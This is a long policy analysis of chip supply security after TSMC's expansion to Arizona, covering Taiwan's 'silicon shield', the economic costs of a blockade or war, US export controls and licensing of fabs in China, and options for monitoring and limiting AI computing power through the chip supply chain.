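The most detailed loss estimate, by Bloomberg Economics, puts the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP. That is close to its January 2024 estimate in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. A year-long blockade would cost the world 5.3% of GDP.

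These results depend heavily on the assumption that one missing chip stops a whole product, so that output falls in proportion to the chip supply. In 2024, Taiwan had 62% of capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for simpler ones, so in the blockade scenario production falls by 60% for advanced electronics and 30% for cars and home electronics. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely in a war, the global loss would exceed 15% of GDP. Losses would be smaller if companies had large stocks of chips or could redesign their products.

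The war estimate also includes many losses that no fab could prevent. It assumes that all trade between China and the United States stops, fighting closes ports in several Asian countries, and financial markets panic. The blockade estimate is a better guide to the value of fabs abroad because most of its losses come from disrupted chip supply.

Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips that the United States imports, according to a November 2023 working paper by staff economists at the US International Trade Commission, summarised by ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank. The paper estimates that if a major disruption stopped that trade, American manufacturers would pay 59% more for logic chips, and American fabs could raise their output by at most 5%. The paper appeared before TSMC's Arizona fab opened, so the United States now starts from a higher output. The limit on expansion still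 applies, because a fab that already runs at full capacity can't make more chips in an emergency and can only change which customers get them.

The Institute for Economics and Peace expects a blockade of Taiwan to reduce world output by 2.8% in the first year, about half of Bloomberg's figure. Rhodium Group, a research firm, instead estimates the sales that chip-using companies would lose.

| Estimate | Event | Loss |
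|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | US-China war, one year | 9.6% of world GDP; 6.6% of US GDP |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, one year | 5.3% of world GDP; 3.2% of US GDP |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade, first year | 2.8% of world output, or $2.7 trillion |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Up to $1.6 trillion a year in company revenue |
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association | Taiwanese foundries stop for one year | About $490 billion in revenue of electronics makers |
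| US International Trade Commission staff | Major disruption of Taiwan's chip exports to the US | Logic chips 59% dearer for US manufacturers |

The revenue figures can't be compared directly with GDP, because a phone maker's revenue includes the value of parts that other companies have already counted. The two blockade models also disagree about how much Taiwan's own economy would shrink, with Vision of Humanity estimating nearly 40% and Bloomberg Economics 12.5%. The estimates are good evidence that a cutoff would be extremely expensive, but they vary too much to show exactly how expensive. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* quotes Rhodium's researchers acknowledging this limit and noting that crucial data on chip supply chains is not public.

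### Is the insurance worth its price?

The fourth premise depends on how likely a cutoff is and how much of the loss the new fabs would prevent. For a country that subsidises fabs, the break-even point is

p = C / (L × r)

Here p is the yearly probability of a cutoff, C the yearly cost of the subsidies, L the country's loss if a cutoff happens, and r the share of that loss that the fabs prevent.

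If all of TSMC's planned $265 billion investment in Arizona earned the 35% American tax credit, and the Treasury paid it out over ten years, the annual cost, C, would be about $9.3 billion. The loss from a year-long blockade, L, is 3.2% of American GDP, or roughly $1 trillion. If new fabs elsewhere reduced Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips from 62% to 50%, they would avoid about a fifth of the loss in advanced electronics by Bloomberg's method, but little of the loss in simpler products. A plausible value for r, the share of the total loss avoided, is therefore between 10% and 20%. The subsidies would pay for themselves if the annual chance of such a blockade were at least 9% when r is 10%, or at least 5% when r is 20%.

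That is a high probability for an event that Bloomberg Economics considers unlikely and would expect to last well under a year. But the calculation understates the value of the subsidies. The fabs would also help in a war or a long energy shortage, and unlike ordinary insurance, they earn money and pay wages even if nothing goes wrong.

*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) uses a much fuller economic model of competition between foundries. In this model, the original CHIPS Act's 25% subsidy is the best rate if the risk of a trade disruption is 35%, and it then raises American welfare by 6%. When the risk is low, the best rate is also low, because buyers all over the world share the benefits while one country's taxpayers bear the cost. Defending the present 35% subsidy on grounds of supply security alone therefore probably requires believing that the risk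 of disruption is substantial.

### The silicon shield, from computers to chips

The phrase "silicon shield" goes back at least to 29 September 2000, when the technology journalist Craig Addison used it in the International Herald Tribune. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) is mainly about computers. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, and TSMC appears in the article as one name in a list, after Acer and Quanta. Addison argued that China would hesitate to disrupt the supply of this hardware, and that American dependence on it made a US defence of Taiwan "highly probable". He compared Taiwan to Kuwait, which an American-led coalition had freed from Iraq in 1991, partly to protect oil supplies.

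Over the next decade, Taiwanese companies moved much of their laptop and phone production to China. In *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield*, Addison (2022) recalls how the silicon shield theory changed as a result. The theory had at first relied on Washington to deter an attack, but a 2009 documentary argued that China would refrain from attacking because it would harm itself, much as nuclear powers avoid war with each other.

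This history counts slightly against the shield argument, because production of most of the goods that made up the original shield left Taiwan and no war followed. Supporters can correctly answer that chips replaced computers as what the world needed from Taiwan. But the argument is hard to test if it fits both the arrival and the departure of an industry.

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, doubts that Taiwan's "silicon shield" works. It separates the shield's two supposed effects, deterring China and assuring American help. Moving fabs to Arizona affects the two very differently.

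### Does dependence deter China?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in 2022 that China's need for TSMC made the company a deterrent, according to the Taipei Times. He also said that an invasion would leave the fabs unable to operate because they rely on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Bloomberg Economics estimates that China's GDP would fall by 8.9% in a blockade and 11% in a war.

A fab in Arizona does almost nothing to reduce the harm China would suffer from losing Taiwan's chips. China can't replace them with advanced American ones, because the United States restricts their export. China's dependence on Taiwan falls when its own foundries improve or when Washington bans more chip sales to it. If the shield works by deterring Beijing, TSMC's move to America barely weakens it, and the second premise of the shield argument fails.

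It is doubtful that Taiwan's importance in chipmaking deters Beijing at all. CFR, the American foreign policy think tank, argues that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 supports this reading. Its conditions for using force include Taiwan's secession and the end of any chance of peaceful unification, but none concerns trade. A leader prepared to fight a war with the United States is unlikely to change course over a shortage of processors.

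Economic costs could still influence China's decisions when Taiwan has not declared independence, such as when to act or whether to impose a blockade rather than continue its pressure. Taiwan's chips may add something to deterrence in those cases, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much.

Dependence might also invite an attack. Addison recalls that Lu Chih-yuan, who led Taiwan's early state chip project, compared the industry to jade in the pocket of a man who can't defend himself. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state-backed think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. This wasn't official policy, and captured fabs would be of little use without Dutch, Japanese and American parts. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper by two American scholars, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China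 invaded.

China might gain more by taking over TSMC intact. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a hypothetical blockade in which TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion and Beijing offers to buy 51% of the company in return for safe passage. Washington would find this harder to respond to than an invasion, because American forces might have to shoot first. The overseas fabs would also be weaker insurance in this scenario, because Beijing's majority stake in TSMC would include the fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto. The American and Japanese governments would surely try to block the transfer, but the engineers and researchers those fabs rely on would remain in Taiwan.

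### Does dependence bring in the United States?

Moving fabs to America could more plausibly weaken Washington's motive to help Taiwan. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, promised to defend Taiwan until 2028, by which time he expected the United States to make its own chips. Opposition politicians in Taiwan take such remarks seriously. After TSMC announced its first extra $100 billion for Arizona in March 2025, Fu Kun-chi, the KMT's chief whip, asked where Taiwan's security would be if TSMC became "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company" (Michigan Public, 2025). In another analysis, CFR notes the fear that an America with its own chips might no longer care about Taiwan.

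The historical record suggests that chips are not the main reason the United States supports Taiwan. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth because the United States wanted to keep Taiwan from Communist control long before the island had a chip industry. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait in 1950, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before Morris Chang founded TSMC. In 1996, American companies still made advanced chips at home, yet the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups when China fired missiles near the island. Chang doesn't regard TSMC as a silicon shield either.

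These cases show that the United States has had other reasons to help, but those reasons may not be enough now that China's forces are far stronger and an intervention would bring much heavier losses. An additional economic reason may therefore matter more than it did in 1996.

Polls give little sign that the new fabs have reduced American support for Taiwan. Glaser (2025) told the Senate that 43% of Americans would send troops to help stop an invasion, up from 35% a year earlier, while 51% were opposed. TSMC more than doubled its Arizona plans in that period. In June 2026, 66% of Americans said that Taiwan's security mattered to their own country (Focus Taiwan, *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S*, 2026). Neither survey shows how a president would respond to an invasion.

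Taiwan's government argues that investment abroad makes the island safer. President Lai Ching-te said in September 2026 that the chip industry's new connections strengthen Taiwan's international ties, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain* (2026). The Stimson Center similarly expects joint work on AI to deepen the American interest in Taiwan's security. Goldstein (2026) agrees in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the investment could have this effect and objects to it for that reason, warning that it may come to look like "a large bribe" that draws the United States into a war. The prediction deserves some weight because both a critic and a supporter of American involvement make it, though neither offers a measurement.

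An Arizona fab that depends on Hsinchu for its next manufacturing process gives Washington, Arizona's politicians and Apple a reason to care what happens in Taiwan. They would have much less reason if the fab had its own research, packaging and suppliers.

Fabs in America could also make it easier for the United States to defend Taiwan. In September 2025 Lutnick argued that if Taiwan made 95% of the chips, America couldn't get the ones it needed to protect the island. A country that loses its supply of processors on the first day of a blockade is under pressure to settle quickly, and some domestic supply would let it hold out longer, which makes its threat to intervene more believable. Relocation may therefore reduce America's motive to help Taiwan but increase its ability to, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

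The shield argument also gives conflicting predictions about when the danger would be greatest. China should attack before the fabs leave if it wants them as a prize, but wait until they have gone if American protection depends on them. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) accepts that dispersal could quite possibly give Beijing a short-term reason to invade, but still favours dispersing the fabs early because the military balance is moving in China's favour.

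### What people in Taiwan think

Belief in the shield is common in Taiwan, but its level varies between surveys. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, asked whether the chip industry could prompt the United States to send forces. The Taipei Times reported that 44.6% thought so and 47.9% didn't. In a different poll in February 2025, 62.5% agreed that chips would lead the United States and other Western countries to intervene, according to the Taipei Times. The questions differ, so the increase may not reflect a change in opinion.

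The same February poll found that 84.8% opposed letting TSMC take its 2 nm process to America under pressure from Trump. A month later, only 42.8% opposed TSMC's expansion in the United States, while 43.8% supported it, according to Taiwan News. The two results suggest that many Taiwanese accept factories abroad if the newest technology stays at home, which is close to the government's position. But in a poll that the Taipei Times cited in October 2025, half of the respondents still feared that TSMC would become "US-SMC".

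Wen-Chin Wu, a political scientist at Academia Sinica, finds that Taiwanese disagree sharply over whether the American fabs strengthen or weaken Taiwan's security, according to APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*. The share of Taiwanese who consider the United States a credible country fell from about 45% in 2021 to 34% in January 2026, the Taipei Times reported. Chips are only one possible cause of the decline. Wu's surveys show that confidence that the United States would defend Taiwan fell by about ten points after Trump's election.

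China tries to increase these doubts. In a November 2026 report, the state-run China News Service quoted Taiwanese newspapers to argue that the United States gets the key technology while Taiwan keeps the geopolitical risk. If such reports persuaded people that resistance was pointless, relocation could weaken Taiwan's defence even without affecting American policy.

So far that hasn't happened. In the January 2026 survey, 58.7% said they would resist a Chinese attack at all costs if American troops didn't come, and 56.5% said they would if the troops came. The difference is smaller than the survey's margin of error, so willingness to fight doesn't seem to depend much on American help. Answers to such questions change with the wording. Wu also finds that younger people are considerably less willing to fight.

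### How much could move without weakening the shield?

The two arguments conflict most directly over how much the Arizona fabs should depend on Taiwan. The fabs provide the best insurance if they can run for years without Taiwan, but that would weaken the tie between Taiwan and the United States. Every step that makes fabs abroad more self-sufficient, such as adding a local research centre or a full set of suppliers, also removes a reason for Washington to protect Taiwan.

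Supply security conflicts only mildly with Taiwan's own security while a small share of advanced chips is made abroad. The first fabs abroad make the supply much safer but only slightly reduce the United States' motive to protect Taiwan. Suppose they prevented a fifth of the $1 trillion that a blockade would cost the United States. That would save $200 billion, and the fabs' output would be enough to keep hospitals, power grids and weapons makers supplied, because governments could direct the first chips to the most urgent uses. A president who would act to prevent a loss of $1 trillion would very probably also act to prevent the remaining loss of $800 billion.

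At a much larger share, the reverse is true, because once the urgent uses have their chips, further fabs mainly protect sales of phones and games consoles, while America's remaining stake in Taiwan keeps shrinking. No calculation gives an exact limit, but even Lutnick's target of 40% would leave most of the supply in Taiwan. The greater danger would be for one foreign country to have high volume, the newest process and independent research all at once. TSMC's published schedules don't lead to that before 2030, and 三立新聞網's *川普奪台灣「矽盾」？專家：2030年前仍完好無損* (2026) cites experts who expect Taiwan's silicon shield to remain intact at least until then.

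A slow pace also gives Taiwan time to adapt. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) points out that Taiwan's central position drives other countries to rely less on it, and recommends "managed diffusion", a controlled spread of production. The N-2 rule is one crude way to control that spread. If Taiwan refused to let any production move abroad, its customers would have more reason to help Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, and Taiwan would lose both business and leverage.

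Statements by American politicians could weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" faster than new fabs in the United States. In July 2026 Trump said that the United States would have 50% of the world chip market by the end of his term. A president who believes that may conclude that Taiwan no longer matters, even if the American fabs are unfinished and their wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging. The Stimson Center supports building fabs in the United States but warns that talk of taking Taiwan's industry and then abandoning the island helps pro-Beijing voices in Taiwan.

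Some measures would improve supply without weakening the shield. Companies could hold larger stocks of chips to cover disruption from an earthquake and the first months of a blockade. Taiwan could store more gas so that its fabs and its population could hold out longer. It could also rely less on chips for its protection. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Stockholm think tank ISDP, argues that Taiwan must make up for a weakening shield with stronger defences. Strengthening them depends on Taiwan's politics as much as on Washington's. In March 2026 a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion ($39 billion) had been stuck for months in the legislature, where the parties that have voiced the most concern about losing TSMC hold the majority.

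## How export controls and factory location affect each other

When TSMC moves production to Arizona, the United States gains less legal power than the announcements suggest, and Taiwan may lose more. American export law already applies to advanced chips made in Hsinchu because the fabs there use American technology. Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean export laws depend much more on territory and nationality, covering goods that leave the country and know-how that residents or national companies take abroad. A finished chip shipped directly from Phoenix to Singapore therefore does not go through Taiwanese customs.

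The difference is one of degree. Washington also relies on nationality, as when it bars American citizens from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, and Taipei can pressure TSMC as a Taiwanese company wherever it builds. But Washington claims something close to a right to license every chip etched or inspected with American machines, while Japan makes no such claim over chips coated with resist in Tokyo Electron machines.

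### One chip, three routes

Suppose Nvidia orders the same accelerator from TSMC in Taiwan and in Arizona. TSMC can't yet package accelerators in Arizona, so the chips could take three routes.

| | Made and packaged in Taiwan | Made in Arizona, packaged in Taiwan | Made and packaged in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of US jurisdiction | American technology in the fab | The wafer's American origin | Export from the United States |
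| Taiwanese export permit | Needed if the chip is on Taiwan's list | Needed if the chip is on Taiwan's list | Not needed |
| Who can hold the shipment | Taiwanese customs | American customs (wafer), then Taiwanese customs (finished chip) | American customs |
| Available now? | Yes | Yes | No; TSMC aims for packaging there before 2029 |

Nvidia needs an American licence on all three routes if the buyer is in China, but normally needs none if the buyer is a German company with a data centre in Frankfurt. The fab's location therefore changes little about what American law forbids, but it does affect how easily American officials can enforce the law. In Phoenix they can seize a shipment or search a warehouse with a warrant, whereas in Taiwan they depend on TSMC's checks and on help from the Taiwanese authorities.

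Taiwan has physical control over accelerator chips made in Arizona only as long as they are sent to Taiwan for packaging. A packaging plant in Phoenix would therefore reduce Taiwan's legal power more than another wafer fab would.

Factory location does affect one part of American licensing policy. The more lenient review that the US government introduced in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200 covers only exports from the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If TSMC made and packaged the H200 in Arizona instead of Taiwan, Nvidia would not import it, so it would apparently avoid the 25% import duty on chips bound for China. The government would then need another way to collect its share of the sale.

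The same licensing policy also influences what TSMC makes in Taiwan. According to the Federal Register, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not divert "global foundry capacity" from American customers who need chips on a similar or newer node. Nearly all of that capacity is in Taiwan, so the US government is using an export licence to protect American customers' access to Taiwanese fabs.

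### The Huawei dies and the foundry rule

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, inside a Huawei AI accelerator. Outside estimates of how many of these dies Huawei obtained range from about 2 million to 3 million. Huawei's main accelerator of 2025 uses two dies, so that would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators, before any losses in packaging. Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators that year, so most of them may have contained TSMC-made dies.

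TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, through which Huawei had obtained the wafers in breach of American rules, and reported the matter to Washington. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. American law applied to all the wafers, but it failed because nobody who could have stopped the order knew who the real customer was. TSMC could have made the same mistake if the fab had been in Arizona.

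The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, which puts more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced it together with new Entity List entries for companies in China and Singapore, Sophgo among them. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, as the law firm WSGR explains. They could originally overcome the presumption in three ways:

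- The US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer, who attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by the US government makes a similar check.

The transistor count is a crude test, but a foundry can check it without trusting the customer's description of what the chip is for. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while the processor in a high-end phone typically has around 20 billion.

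The rule of 19 November 2026, which limits overseas data centres, also closed the second and third of these ways to many designers. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a designer can no longer use them if it or its ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Those designers need American approval or a licence. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

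The effect on Asian fabs was immediate. TSMC told its staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below until the customer had a licence. TSMC will generally offer those customers only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. A source told The Straits Times that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until that day.

Samsung also paused some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, as Samsung customers, though it isn't clear how many of their orders stopped. Phone chips are affected too, because a Chinese designer can no longer avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip isn't meant for AI. An industry source expected Washington to license most phone chips but thought the wait could disrupt production.

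Neither Taiwan nor South Korea had to pass a law for this to happen, but their companies bear part of the cost. Six of the 24 packaging companies approved to check transistor counts are South Korean, including Samsung, and they may lose business from designers in the countries now excluded. The rule denies China good chips, but it will probably also send some Chinese orders to the country's own foundry, SMIC, where designers already compete for 7 nm capacity.

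### Paying companies not to expand in China

Washington also uses its subsidies to influence where companies don't build. A company that accepts a CHIPS Act grant agrees not to expand its chipmaking materially in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023 sets the limits:

- An advanced fab may increase its capacity by no more than 5%.
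- An older fab, such as one that makes logic chips at 28 nm or above, may add no more than 10%.
- A company may go further with older chips if at least 85% of the output ends up in products that people use in the host country.

The department can demand the whole grant back if a company breaks these terms or does certain joint research with restricted Chinese organisations. TSMC's Nanjing fab makes about 60,000 wafers a month. If the 5% limit applied to all of them, TSMC could add 3,000 a month.

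The tax credit has a similar condition, which matters more because the credit is worth more. The Treasury can reclaim the credit if the company expands materially in China within ten years. TSMC's grant is $6.6 billion, but a 35% credit on all of its planned Arizona spending would come to almost $93 billion, so no expansion in Nanjing could be worth the risk of losing it.

The grant rule defines expansion by floor space. A company that adds a cleanroom or a production line uses up its allowance, but one that replaces old machines with better ones in the same building generally doesn't. Export controls cover these upgrades, because the new machines need a licence.

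### Yearly permission for foreign-owned fabs

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Each company makes roughly a third or more of its output of one type of memory in China, so when the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it also put its allies' factories at risk. Washington gave the companies temporary exemptions and then, from October 2023, made them "validated end users", which let them bring in approved American machines indefinitely without individual licences. TSMC's Nanjing fab later received the same status.

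The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the Korean companies' status, and within days it told TSMC that it would lose its status too. The withdrawals took effect on 31 December. The department said it would license what the fabs needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It then granted all three companies licences covering 2026.

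As of 9 December 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix had not received their licences for 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. TSMC also needs a new licence for Nanjing. If the current licences expire without replacements, the fabs will still be able to operate on 1 January with the machines they have, but they would lose access to new American machines and, in time, to some spare parts.

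The MATCH Act text that congressional negotiators released on 8 December keeps the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs in China. Edaily's *美NDAA 반도체 3법…삼전닉스 中공장은 예외* (2026) reports that the exemption covers the Korean plants if they meet its conditions. The plants would still need the annual licences.

One-year licenses make it hard for chipmakers to plan, because lithography machines can take more than a year to arrive and memory makers have to upgrade regularly to lower their cost per chip. A former senior Commerce Department official, quoted in Edaily's *前 美상무부 관리 "삼성·SK 中공장, 1년 허가에 구형 공장 전락 우려* (2026), warned that annual licensing could gradually leave the Korean fabs making outdated chips. He also questioned whether that would serve American or Korean interests during a worldwide memory shortage.

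For now, the uncertainty seems to have led the companies to spend sooner. Both are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). Samsung confirmed that it was modernising its plant in close coordination with Washington (Kommersant, 2026, *Reuters*). Evidently, either the department's policy against upgrades is less strict in practice than on paper, or Samsung is doing much of the work with machines that don't need an American licence.

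Officials took a harder line on the Dalian licences that SK Hynix had tied to its New York plan. The company argued that filling a cleanroom it had built in 2023 wasn't expansion, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). That argument is close to the CHIPS Act's definition of expansion, but export licensing officials don't have to use that definition. By early November they still had not formally refused the licences.

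These measures have made China a poor place for foreign companies to build new fabs, but they don't ensure that those companies will build in the United States instead. For example, SK Hynix's largest new projects are in South Korea, where its engineers are based and it can get a 20% tax credit.

### What governments trade for what

American officials decide on tariffs, subsidies and export licences at the same time and often in the same department, so they may trade one for another. The evidence that they do varies a lot in strength.

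| Offer | Wanted in return | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese investment in American fabs | Lower chip tariffs | Memorandum of January 2026 |
| Malaysian alignment with US export controls | A lower general tariff | Trade agreement of October 2025 |
| Chinese mineral exports | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Truce of November 2025 |
| American licences for H200 sales to China | 25% of the proceeds | Trump's statement and the duty that followed |
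| SK Hynix's New York fabs | Licences for machines in Dalian | Unnamed sources; no deal |
| Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC | Possibly better tariff terms | Timing only |

Malaysia's agreement is the clearest documented exchange of tariff relief for export-control cooperation. Malaysia promised to align itself with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. Four months later, the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the tariff Malaysia had bargained to reduce. Any government that adopts export controls in exchange for tariff relief risks being left with the controls after the tariff changes, because it may already have written them into its own law.

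Nothing this explicit is public for Taiwan. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, during tariff negotiations, and may have hoped this would count in its favor. But the duty-free quota in the later memorandum depends on how much capacity a company builds in America, not on Taiwan's controls on China.

South Korea is in the most uncomfortable position because it faces three kinds of American pressure. American officials limit what Korean companies can install in China and want them to build in the United States. The US trade representative also cites South Korea's expansion at home as a case of excess capacity, although 권 notes that the proposed duties exclude chips. Lee describes how the Chinese state newspaper Global Times used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

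There is little sign in the formal rules that pressure over factories and tariffs has weakened cooperation on export controls. No major ally has repealed a chip control in response to a tariff, Taiwan and the EU both extended theirs in 2025, and Samsung and TSMC obeyed the November rule within days. Trust has suffered more. The Stimson Center says that Washington's forceful approach to moving chipmaking has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States. Any damage to controls would probably show first in work that outsiders can't see, such as how quickly a licensing officer passes on the name of a suspicious buyer.

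Washington could also use up its leverage over South Korea, which comes largely from the Korean-owned fabs in China. If those fabs fall behind under annual licences, their owners will have less to lose there. The companies would still depend on American machines at home, but cutting off machines for a fab in South Korea would hurt Nvidia, which needs the memory chips, so Washington would find that threat much harder to carry out.

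### Taiwan's two-day experiment

In September 2025, Taiwan tried to use its chip exports to put diplomatic pressure on South Africa. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had downgraded Taiwan's unofficial embassy and wanted it to leave Pretoria. On 23 September, Taiwan's International Trade Administration announced that exporters would soon need approval to send 47 kinds of chip-related goods to South Africa. Two days later, Taiwan suspended the plan before it took effect because South Africa had asked for talks.

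South Africa responded quickly, but only with an offer to talk. It also pointed out that it supplies the platinum-group metals that chipmakers use. It had not restored the office's status when Taiwan suspended the restriction. The restriction never came into force, so nobody knows how much harm it would have done.

A Taiwanese ban on chip exports to South Africa probably would have been easy to avoid. Taiwan can stop a chip at its own ports, but a South African company could have bought many of the same chips from a distributor in Singapore or inside a finished product from China. TSMC's advanced chips also belong mostly to American customers, and a ban would have interfered with their sales. The United States can follow a chip through several resales and punish the last seller, but Taiwan has no comparable power.

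The threat would be stronger against a large country, because no distributor could replace millions of processors. It would be strongest against the United States, which depends most on those processors. But the United States also supplies Taiwan's weapons, so Taiwan would take the greatest risk by using the threat there. Taiwan has a less visible form of influence too, because TSMC decides which customers get scarce capacity. Each fab built abroad with its own packaging will reduce the share of that capacity that Taiwan's government could withhold.

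### Who could limit or monitor AI chips

Governments have few practical ways to control the most powerful AI systems, and controlling chips is one of the better ones. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): large clusters of chips are detectable, governments can deny people access to chips, officials can count them, and only a few companies make them. Software and ideas are much harder to control because anyone can copy them easily.

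The November rule already uses computing power this way in its threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Linked data centres count as one if they share resources as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster, and the rule still applies if the owner repurposes the chips after buying them. The Chip Security Act, which is in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, would go further. The version introduced in 2025 would require exported accelerators to have a way to confirm their location.

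A more ambitious system could start at the fab. Inspectors would compare the number of accelerators a company declares with the number it should have been able to make:

expected accelerators = wafers × usable accelerators per wafer

TSMC's first Arizona fab could supply 6 million Blackwell accelerators a year if each wafer yielded 25. But foundries keep their yields secret. If the true number were 27, inspectors who assumed 25 would not notice 480,000 accelerators going missing each year. Those would match the arithmetic speed of about 1.1 million H100s, which is more than Huawei's output for 2026. Inspectors would therefore also have to count chips at the packaging plant or check them against sales of high-bandwidth memory, since each Blackwell accelerator needs eight stacks of it and only three companies make it in large volumes.

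One view is that spreading fabs among allies would preserve this kind of control. TSMC would own the fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Kumamoto, and they would all use EUV machines from ASML. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, but still only a handful. The control system would also be more likely to survive a war over Taiwan. In November, Washington formally repealed most of an earlier plan to require licenses for advanced chips in nearly every country, but it kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for those chips.

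This argument is convincing about the technical means of control, but less so about whether the governments would use them together, since the same allies haven't managed to agree on who may service a DUV machine.

The opposite view is that relocation shifts power to Washington alone. The United States already has the leading chip designers, the largest AI companies and a claim of jurisdiction over foreign fabs. With domestic fabs and packaging, it would also have physical possession of many of the chips, and Taiwan could no longer block shipments of those chips.

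The United States recently licensed accelerator sales to China without giving any ally a vote, although TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD accelerators, about a quarter of those the companies had applied to sell, according to 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, China would have received at least as much computing power as Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. About 272,000 of the approved accelerators were for companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military.

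That example also suggests that American law already gives Washington most of this power, before the Arizona fabs make much difference. Relocation instead changes the allies' ability to object. Today Taiwan could in principle physically stop finished chips from leaving the island. With production in Arizona, allies could object only by withholding Korean memory, Japanese photoresist or Dutch machines. A memory embargo would stop production of new accelerators within weeks or months, but an American fab could run for years on the lithography machines it has. From 2028 a fab in Kumamoto should give Japan's government physical control over some 3 nm chips, which it doesn't have now. Moving production to Japan would therefore spread power among the allies rather than concentrate it in the United States, as moving it to Arizona does.

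The form of an international agreement to limit or monitor AI computing power would depend on how many governments controlled chip production. If several did, all of them would have to take part, because one that refused could supply everyone else. But the agreement could also bind the United States, since the others could withhold chips or memory from an American company that broke it. Taiwan's participation would be awkward, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and a chip agreement could use the same formula if Beijing accepted it again.

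If Washington alone controlled production, fewer governments would have to sign an agreement, and it might be quicker to enforce. But the companies that most needed restraining would be American, and Washington would have an interest in their success while enforcing the agreement against them. Other countries would have good reason to insist on foreign inspectors in Phoenix, which no American government has offered.

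China is a problem for both versions. Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's, so an agreement made soon could cover nearly all the world's new AI computing power without including any Chinese fab. That won't last if Chinese production grows, and the controls give China more reason to expand it. To include SMIC's fabs, the coalition would probably have to offer something in return, most obviously supervised access to better chips. The H200 licences were a small trial of this approach, with limits on volume and checks on customers. Even there, Nvidia reportedly named companies suspected of chip smuggling in its applications as possible installers of the equipment, and had rated the risk of diversion through them as low.
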